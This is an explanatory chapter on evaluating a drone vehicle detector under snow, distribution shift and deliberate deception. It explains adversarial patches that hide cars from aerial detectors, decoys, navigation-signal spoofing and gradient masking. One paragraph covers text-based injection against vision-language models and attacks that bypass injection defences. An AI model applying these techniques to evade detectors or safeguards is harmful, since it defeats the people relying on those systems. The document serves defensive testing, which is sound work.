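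### Holding out whole places and dates

All these calculations assume independent images, but consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023) presents drone videos of cars in northern Sweden, with 26,313 labelled cars in 8,450 frames. The drone cruised at 13 metres per second and recorded some videos at 25 frames per second, so it moved about half a metre between frames. If a developer split such frames at random between training and test sets, the test set would contain the same cars in the same places as the training data, and the score would be too high.

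The remedy is to keep entire villages and entire dates out of the training data and use them only for testing. The number of held-out villages then limits how much the team can conclude. Suppose it holds out five villages, labels a thousand images from each and measures accuracies of 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 72%. The average is 90%. Treating the 5,000 images as independent gives a margin of less than 1 point, but that margin applies only to the average for those five villages. For the average over all villages like them, the usual calculation from five values gives a margin of about 13 points. Adding ten villages would narrow this margin, but another thousand images from the same five would hardly change it. The team should also find out why accuracy was so low in the fifth village.

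### Separating snow from everything that comes with it

A difference between slices does not show what caused it. The conditions that Mokayed and colleagues recorded for their 22 videos are a good illustration:

| Snow on the ground | Videos | Height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 120 m |
| Minimal, 0–1 cm | 7 | 130–200 m |
| Fresh, 1–2 cm | 4 | 250 m |
| Fresh, 5–10 cm | 8 | 250 m |
| Fresh, 10–15 cm | 2 | 250 m |

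All the videos with fresh snow were shot from 250 m and all the others from 200 m or lower, so if a detector did worse on the deeper snow, the cause could be the snow or the height. It could also be the sky, which was overcast or densely clouded in every video with minimal snow and clear in every video with 5 to 10 cm. Some of the high flights used a sharper video setting, which gives cars about as many pixels as on the low flights, so an evaluator could compare videos in which cars appear about the same size. But the collection has no videos that can separate the effect of snow from the other effects of height. The drone team can avoid this problem by flying the same routes at the same heights before and after snowfall.

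Hidden differences of this kind can even make bad weather look helpful. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) used two winter driving datasets to test five detectors that find cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They counted the laser returns from falling snow in each frame and sorted the frames into bins with similar numbers of cars. In both datasets, scores rose as snowfall grew heavier, although Yang and Bos had expected them to fall.

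Yang and Bos then removed the returns from falling snow and ran the detectors again. In the collection with the heavier snowfall, scores improved by an average of 6.72%, which suggests that the snowflakes had hurt detection. But the upward trend across the bins remained, so something else was causing it. Further analysis of that collection linked detection mainly to how far away a car was and how many laser points it returned. Snowfall intensity had almost no predictive value. Yang and Bos suggest that snow settling on cars makes them larger and better at scattering laser light back to the sensor, but they have not yet tested this explanation. These lidar results may not transfer to the drone team's cameras, because snow on a car in a white field probably makes the car harder for a camera to detect. The warning about slices still applies to cameras, because frames in a bin labelled "heavy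 snow" may differ from other frames in more than snowfall.

### Adding degradation in steps

Degrading images artificially avoids hidden differences between test conditions because the evaluator changes one thing and keeps the rest of the image the same. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) describes tests of two networks that find people in drone images, with and without artificial snowflakes added. The simpler network's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 58.2%, and that of the stronger one, a ResNet, fell from 94.3% to 89.7%. The stronger network lost fewer percentage points, but its error rate still nearly doubled, from 5.7% to 10.3%.

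The team would learn more from testing in steps than from a single comparison. It could reduce the contrast of its clear-weather images in ten steps, measure accuracy at each one, and note where accuracy falls below the claimed level. It could then use these results to set a minimum contrast, which might replace visibility in the operating conditions.

Artificial changes may leave out the effects that matter most. Snowflakes drawn over an image do not cover a car's bonnet or hide the edge of a road. Yang and Bos make a similar criticism of lidar simulations, which mostly model snow in the air and omit snow on surfaces. The drone team should therefore compare artificial and real snow at a few sites before relying on artificial snow for the rest.

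### From ImageNet to current models

Most benchmark research on shift builds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity.

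*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa, Marklund and colleagues, 2021) tested models on changes that occur in practice rather than artificial ones, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years of satellite images. In its tumour-detection task, a standard model was about 93% accurate on held-back tissue images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and about 70% accurate on images from a new hospital.

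Accuracy fell in all of these tests, but better models often stayed better. Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) compared many models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found that accuracy after a shift often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy before it. The line appears after a transformation with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

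Suppose a = 1 and b = −1.39. A detector that was 95% accurate in clear weather would then be expected to be 60% accurate over snow, and one that was 98% accurate in clear weather would be expected to reach about 75%. If the drone team could rely on such a line, it could choose its detector with the ordinary test and would need to measure only a few models over snow to estimate a and b.

Models that learn from different data can have the same accuracy on a standard test but very different accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared the early vision-language model CLIP with a conventional classifier that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3% and the conventional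 classifier 32.6%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, so unusual views were probably more familiar to it. Developers who start from such a model may get a more robust detector.

Salaudeen, Zhang, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which the line fails. They found groups, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. These groups do not represent typical images because they came from a deliberate search, but an opponent can search for them too. The team can use the line to decide which detectors to try first, but it needs to measure accuracy in each slice before it makes a claim.

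### Figures from military systems

Public figures for military image recognition are rarer and much less precise than benchmark results. In the best-known case involving an unfamiliar angle, the Air Force program failed on missiles seen from nearly overhead. Air Force Times says its 25% accuracy was "in real conditions", but the original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes a test in which the program received data from a different sensor. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the test does not isolate the effect of the angle. The report also gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown.

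The evidence on snow is thinner still. *Point, click, destroy* mentions Maven's difficulty with snow in Ukraine but gives no rate. The closest published number is from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. None of these accounts gives the number of images or an interval. They are good evidence that large falls happen, but a poor basis for estimating how far another system's accuracy would fall.

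False detections receive less attention. The review reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If each of the drone team's images covered 0.4 km², that rate would mean four false vehicle detections per image, forty times the limit the team claimed.

The Air Force report also explains why military developers often cannot fill the gaps in their training data. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and street lights from any angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Many developers turn to artificial images, which may not resemble real ones. Labelling is a large job even when real images are available. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to the review, and of more than 1,500 algorithms only about two dozen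 remained for use in Ukraine.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In the first week of snow, the drone team will have thousands of new images but no labels for them. Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy without labels, but each depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the training data.

The simplest method is the weighted average from earlier. If the team knows that snow now appears in 70% of images, it can calculate an accuracy of 70.5% without labelling any new images. For continuous variables, the same method gives each old test image a weight of Q(x)/P(x), so images of a kind that has become more common count for more. This works under covariate shift if the old test set contains every kind of image that now occurs. If it contains no snow images, P(x) is zero for the new ones, and reweighting the old images can't estimate accuracy on snow.

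Another method assumes label shift. Suppose the detector that marks 95% of vehicle patches and 1% of background patches now marks 3.82% of all patches. If π is the share of patches with vehicles, then 0.95π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.0382, so π is 3%. The team can then calculate how many of the marks are false. But if snow had reduced the detection rate from 95% to 60%, the same 3.82% would mean that nearly 4.8% of patches contain vehicles, and the team could not detect the difference from the count of marks.

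*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan, Lipton and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions from its confidence. The method uses labelled images from the original conditions to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 95% accurate on those images, 95% of them exceed the threshold. The estimated accuracy in new conditions is the share of new images above the same threshold, so if 80% of the snow images exceed it, the estimate is 80%. The method did well on many benchmarks, but it assumes that confidence falls in step with accuracy. The Air Force program's confidence stayed high while it was mostly wrong, so an estimate based on that confidence would probably have been far too high.

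Other methods compare several models, because two models that often disagree cannot both be accurate. Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that where accuracy follows a straight line, the rate of agreement between neural networks tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the team could use it to estimate a and b. The method fails if the models share a mistake. For example, five detectors that have all learned to look for pale roads may agree perfectly while all missing the vehicles in a snowed-in village.

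Any method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data needs an assumption, however good the technique. Two provinces could produce exactly the same winter images, half of which contain one white mound and no other possible vehicle. In one province all the mounds are heaps of gravel, and in the other they are all buried cars. A detector that leaves every mound unmarked, and is right about everything else, is 100% accurate in the first province and 50% accurate in the second. Any method that uses only the images and the detector's outputs must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 75% is wrong by 25 points in each province, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that identifying a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible model.

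A small labelled sample can reveal errors in an accuracy estimate that thousands of unlabelled images cannot. If the team picks 100 of the new snow images at random, has people determine the correct answers, checking on the ground where necessary, and finds that the detector got 60 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%. That interval is too wide to support a claim about the detector's accuracy, but it is enough to reject the confidence method's estimate of 80%.

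## Testing against inputs made to deceive the classifier

A random sample of snow images shows how well the vehicle detector works over snow, but it will almost never contain an image designed to deceive the detector. Testers have to make such images themselves. The reason the detector is vulnerable determines how they make them and how much they can conclude from a failed attack.

### Why a small change can flip a decision

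The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the weights average 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. An opponent who wants a lower score darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Together these changes lower the score by

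10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

In the earlier softmax example, the raw number for "vehicle" exceeded the one for "background" by 2, which gave a vehicle score of 0.88. Subtracting 5 from that difference leaves −3, and the vehicle score falls to about 0.05. A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, so a person would probably not notice it.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.05 in size and each of 10,000 pixels goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000, or 0.05. That is a hundredth of the deliberate change, so a detector that works well on noisy images may still fail when an opponent chooses the changes.

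Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over small changes to the input. The gradient, which measures how fast the error grows as each pixel gets brighter, then takes the place of a linear model's weights. In their best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an invisible change, classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

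An opponent needs a model to compute a gradient, but it does not have to be the one he wants to deceive. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why such attacks transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered images so that a network mistook each one for a different class, labelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well above chance on ordinary images with correct labels. The faint patterns in the alterations therefore carried real information about the classes. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack that uses one can work on all of them.

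### What an opponent can do on the ground

Someone on the ground can change only some of the pixels, but can change those by a large amount. The drone team's opponent has a panel that fills about 120 pixels from 600 m. If those pixels start at mid-grey in the linear example, he can move each by up to 0.5, which lowers the linear score by 120 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 3. The vehicle score then drops from 0.88 to 0.27, and the detector no longer marks the vehicle.

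Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied nearly this attack. A driver sticks a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on the roof of his car to hide the car from an aerial detector. The same pattern has to work in every image, despite printing, blur and changes in size, angle and brightness. They call such a patch a cheap and persistent way to corrupt everything that depends on the detector's output. The view from above helps the attacker, because little comes between the camera and the roof and the angle varies less than at street level. However, the main experiments used a fixed camera over a street, so a drone that moves and changes height may be harder to deceive.

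The paper measures robustness by the detector's average confidence, but the drone team promised to limit the share of cars it misses. An average of 0.6 could mean that every treated car scores 0.6 and the detector marks them all, or that six cars in ten score 1, the other four score 0, and the detector misses 40%.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of printed patch designed to hide people from detectors, at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches became less effective as the camera moved back to 9 m and as the light got brighter. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of facing the patch. The drone team's camera tilts at most 30° from straight down, so it sees a panel on a flat roof within that range.

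An attacker can use camouflage and decoys without computing a model's gradients. Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. In September 2024 The War Zone reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had explained that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. This is a credible official account of the tyres' purpose, but it does not measure how well they worked. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators seem to have chosen those targets, so the case shows that decoys can deceive people and only suggests that they might deceive a detector.

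An opponent can also deceive a sensor directly, for instance with false satellite-navigation signals that shift the position a drone computes. The drone team uses that position to check whether an image comes from inside the province. In its adversary model, the team assumes that the opponent cannot touch the drones, but it does not account for signals he could transmit from the ground. The team's claim about the opponent also leaves out decoys. It covers only hidden vehicles and excess alarms, so it would still hold even if a search party wasted a day on a field of inflatable trucks.

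Components that process language may also treat text in their input as an instruction. Someone can hide instructions in a document, or write them on a sign that a vision-language model will read. Even a single word can mislead a model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences against hidden instructions and related manipulation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. A team that uses a language-processing component should test it with misleading text in its input and limit what its output can trigger.

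### Planning and running the tests

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The method covers the computer infrastructure around the model, the model's performance (including on unfamiliar inputs), and attacks designed for machine learning. The assessors first agree on the goal, scope and adversary model, then assemble a team. They gather information, find the points where data and settings reach the model, and plan and carry out attacks and performance tests. Finally, they trace the effects on the whole system and write a report that also lists what they could not assess.

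The assessors should be independent of the developers, partly to protect their careers from retaliation. Smith and colleagues rate access to the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for testing attacks on the model. For testing attacks on the infrastructure, they rate access to the data sets as low priority and to the real operating environment as critical. A contractor who receives only a finished drone can therefore examine its software but cannot properly carry out the rest of the assessment.

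The adversary model determines which attacks to try. Because the drone team's opponent has copies of the detector and the monitor, the testers have to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defence finds and removes printed patches, the testers search for a pattern that it leaves in place. If the defence makes random choices, they search for a pattern that works on average over many of those choices. The team's claim covers the detector and the monitor together, so an attack counts as successful only if the detector leaves the truck unmarked and the monitor raises no alarm. A garish panel that hides the truck from the detector but triggers an alarm does not count.

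Testers start with digital tests because they are cheap. They paste candidate panels into thousands of images and keep the designs that work best. They then print those designs and fly over them, so that the test includes the effects of real paint, air, lens and image compression. They need fresh sites for the final measurement, as they do when choosing between copies of the detector. They should also fly over a blank panel, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle. Finally, they should try the panels against an undefended detector, because a panel that cannot deceive it is of little use for testing the defence.

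With 100 independent treated vehicles, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most 20% get through only if 13 or fewer do. Invented results might look like this, with a net added to the opponent's means:

| Treatment | Got through in digital test, of 100 | Got through in flight test, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank panel | 6 | 7 |
| Panel computed on a public detector | 25 | 12 |
| Panel computed on the team's detector and monitor | 58 | 31 |
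| Net over a third of the vehicle | Not simulated | 22 |

The panel computed on a public detector stays within the limit in flight, but the claim covers an opponent with copies of both programs. That opponent's panel gets 31 vehicles through, which exceeds the limit, so testing only the first panel would have missed the failure. The net, which took no computing, also exceeds the limit. Even if all four treatments had stayed within the limit, the team would have evidence only about the attacks it tried. Ruling out every allowed change requires a proof, called a certificate.

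The infrastructure tests can be much simpler. Smith and colleagues note that an attacker can subvert a model by swapping its saved file, altering data on its way to the model, or changing a threshold in a settings file. If an intruder raised the drone team's marking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the vehicle that scored 0.88 would go unmarked even with no panel on its roof. The testers can make such changes on a copy of the system and see whether anything detects them. A successful attack would show how much the claim depends on the security of the team's computers, but it would not refute the claim, because the team's adversary model excludes this intrusion.

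### How a defence can pass without working

A classifier can also pass the test without being robust. Suppose a developer multiplies both raw numbers from the softmax example by 100, so that their difference grows from 2 to 200. No decision changes, because the larger number stays larger. But the vehicle score is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient computed from that score becomes zero. An attack that relies on this gradient has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. The classifier then appears perfectly robust, although the same small change to the pixels would still flip the decision. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

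Defensive distillation, a published defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It in effect made a network's raw output scores much larger, which made the gradients those attacks relied on vanish. Carlini and Wagner (2017) then designed attacks that avoided this problem, and reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that these succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

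Many other defences have failed in a similar way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. It broke six of those completely and one partly. By 2020 most developers knew to test with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry still broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including some whose developers had tried such attacks. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences too. They found that defences with complex or random models held up relatively well. That may reflect real strength, but those models are also the hardest to attack competently.

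*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and the guidance by Carlini and colleagues describe several warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack computed on a different model works better than one that uses the defended model itself. Full access should help.
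- Random changes deceive the model in cases where the gradient attack finds nothing.
- Raising the limit on the changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit at all. An unlimited opponent could replace the truck with a picture of an empty road, so the fault must lie in the attack.

Developers can also measure the wrong thing. When Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, the one that located patches most accurately was not the one that best helped the detector find the people behind them. They measured detection by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed people and false detections. Without a defence, the score averaged about 31. The best defence raised the average to about 77, but it scored only 56 in its worst combination of attack and detector, which the opponent would choose. Another defence averaged 76 but took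 about 30 seconds per image, so one computer running it could process fewer than 3,000 of the drone team's 10,000 images a day.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most thoroughly tested way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Instead of the ordinary average error, it chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average of the worst-case error,

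max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over every change δ within the limit.

For each batch of training images, the computer alters the images to deceive the model, then adjusts the model to classify them correctly. If the attack takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a fixed set of strong attacks and restricts defences that would hide gradients from those attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Without hardening, a model's accuracy falls to almost zero under such attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024)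 reports about 74% accuracy under attack and 94% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much, a large model by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) scored about 60% under attack and 79% without it. Newer entries may do somewhat better.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to about 90%, and that reaching this level would be impractical. They estimate that people also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer show the original object. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test itself. Robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs is still far below what a military user would want, and it measures resistance only to small pixel changes. A model that resists those changes may still fail when someone covers part of a truck with a panel.

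Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, while a team at a new aerial site may have labelled only a few hundred. They report that training against pixel changes can lower accuracy on clean images by up to 20%, and that another method of hardening object detectors reduced average precision by 36%. Their own defence trains the model without computing attacks. It blacks out the background around each labelled car and puts patches of random pixels on the cars. It also includes the original images in training so that the model does not learn to mark anything that isn't black.

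With fewer than 1,000 training images, this approach kept confidence on clean images above 0.90 and raised confidence under attack by up to 0.32 over the best existing defences. The 0.32 gain is from the most favourable comparison, but the approach suits the drone team because it uses labels the team already has. Blacking out the background might also discourage the detector from relying on pale roads, which would help it over snow.

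Whether hardening pays depends on how many vehicles the opponent treats. Suppose the ordinary detector misses 4% of untreated vehicles and 60% of treated ones, while a hardened version misses 8% and 20%. If q is the share of vehicles that he treats, the totals are equal when

4(1 − q) + 60q = 8(1 − q) + 20q,

which gives q = 1/11, or about 9%. Below that share, the hardened detector misses more vehicles overall. It also breaks the team's first claim, which allows at most 5% of misses without interference. But the opponent chooses q, and he will treat more vehicles once he learns that panels work.

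### From GARD to SABER

The US government has funded two research programmes that follow the same shift from models to whole systems. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had specified in advance. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's public products, including a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a collection of photographs of printed patches, and deliberately simple practice defences from Google. Another product is Armory, a testbed in which researchers can vary the scenario to check that a defence gives repeatable results (DARPA, 2021).

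By March 2024 GARD was winding down, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, but he gave no measurement of how much protection the defences provide. GARD's clearest public achievement is therefore better testing tools, which matter because many weak defences in this field have passed poor tests.

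A year later DARPA presented a successor in spirit, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build a red team that serves as an example for others. A red team attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier testing had been "overly focused on the model". His programme presentation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points of attack, from the scene and the sensors to the training database and the feed into the finished model. The red team may combine physical tricks, computed attacks, computer intrusion and electronic warfare.

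The plan runs for 24 months: four of preparation, nine of exercises against a self-driving ground vehicle, nine against a drone, and two to write up the lessons. In the first exercise, the red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed. In the second, it tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Within each nine-month exercise, R should rise to 20% above its starting value by the sixth month, with a goal of 40% by the ninth. For the drone, the slides give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, that would lower R when more missions fail, so the evaluators presumably have to use the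 success rate there.

SABER is still at an early stage. In February 2026 DARPA awarded contracts of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. BAE's work runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026). If the original schedule runs from the same date, the ground-vehicle exercises began around June 2026 and the drone exercises will begin around March 2027. No results appear to be public yet.

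### Would a real opponent compute anything?

The need for SABER is evidence in a long dispute about whether real opponents would use computed attacks or simpler methods. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated computed attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

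Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had made a related criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must keep changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. An opponent who wants to hide a truck does not care whether the image looks altered, as long as nobody responds. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined phishing pages that had deceived a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos.

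In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre retells a DARPA official's account of eight US Marines who tried to approach a robot that had learned to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of the eight. The system had learned to recognize people walking, and the Marines defeated it without knowing its parameters.

Those who favour testing against computed attacks reply that armies do not publish their successful deceptions, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. An expert needs to compute a pattern only once, after which anyone can print it. Wang and colleagues' roof patches are visible and can be used in the physical world, and their attacker could start from a public model. Attacks are also coming to require less expertise, since the toolboxes that help defenders test their models can help attackers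 too. Finally, a computed attack can reveal how badly a detector could fail before an opponent finds an easier way to cause the same failure.

That last argument holds only if the computed attack and the cheap trick change the image in comparable ways. Resistance to tiny pixel changes is no evidence of resistance to nets or somersaults. SABER's formula offers a more practical comparison because it includes time and cost. In the drone team's flight tests, the classifier caught 69 of 100 vehicles treated with the best panel and 78 of 100 treated with the net. If it catches 95 of 100 untreated vehicles, P is 0.73 for the panel and 0.82 for the net. Suppose that the panel scores 0.9 for time and 0.8 for cost, the net scores 0.1 for both, and all three weights are equal. R is then about 1.2 for the panel and 2.9 for the net, so most opponents would probably try the net first, even though it lets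 fewer vehicles through.

Slides from Carnegie Mellon SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) repeat a criticism that attackers in research optimise efficiency "often without thorough consideration of real-world impact". They suggest designing attacks to make the whole system behave as harmfully as possible. For the drone team, that means starting with nets, decoys and false position signals, which take little expertise. The tests should also include the computed panel, because an opponent with copies of both programs, €50,000 and three months could plausibly make one. Invisible changes to every pixel deserve much less of the budget unless the opponent can alter images after the camera takes them, and an opponent with that access could also remove the truck from the images altogether.

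## Proving limits on how far an input change can mislead

The drone team's flight tests gave evidence only about the panels and nets that the team tried. A certificate covers every change within a stated limit, including changes that nobody has thought of. For a classifier f, an image x and a limit ε, it is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size ε or less.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an allowed change that alters the answer), or stop without deciding. Each proof covers one image, so developers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and the verifier can certify. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, an attack changes the answer for 20 of those, and a verifier certifies 55. Then between 55 and 70 of the correctly classified images resist every allowed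 change. The range narrows if a better attack changes more answers or a better verifier certifies more images.

### Propagating bounds through a network

One way to find a proof is to calculate the range of values that each neuron can take while the input varies within the limit. Consider a tiny classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that replace negative results with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

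h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The classifier labels an input "vehicle" if y is positive. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 0.5, so the label is "vehicle".

If an opponent can change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so y is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This is still positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer.

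With a limit of 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3, or −0.1, and the proof fails. But the calculation was too pessimistic. It combined the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 0.45, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 0.75. Splitting the problem in two solves this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.3. Since x₂ is at least 0.25, y is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.4.

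Both cases are positive, so the answer is certified after all. The true limit for this input is 0.25, twice the limit provable with the simple ranges. Larger changes can make y negative. For example, y is −0.1 when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1.

Practical verifiers pass linear formulas from layer to layer, which lose less information than plain ranges, and split the problem into cases where the bounds are still too loose. Splitting makes verification slow because thirty neurons that could each be zero or positive give up to about a billion cases, although good verifiers can rule out most of them in groups.

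### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for every pixel value. If a copy gets the winning answer with probability p, then no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

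can alter the majority. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this formula and showed that no larger radius is possible if p is all that is known about the classifier.

Moving the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the winning answer's probability can fall. For the worst classifier consistent with p, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that is about 0.91 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.63 at a distance of 1. The certified radius is the distance at which the probability reaches one half, here 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

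Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It guesses the winning answer from a small batch of copies and then classifies a fresh, larger batch. If all n copies in the second batch receive that answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For n = 688 this is 0.99, which is enough for the radius of 1.16. Using 100,000 unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9.

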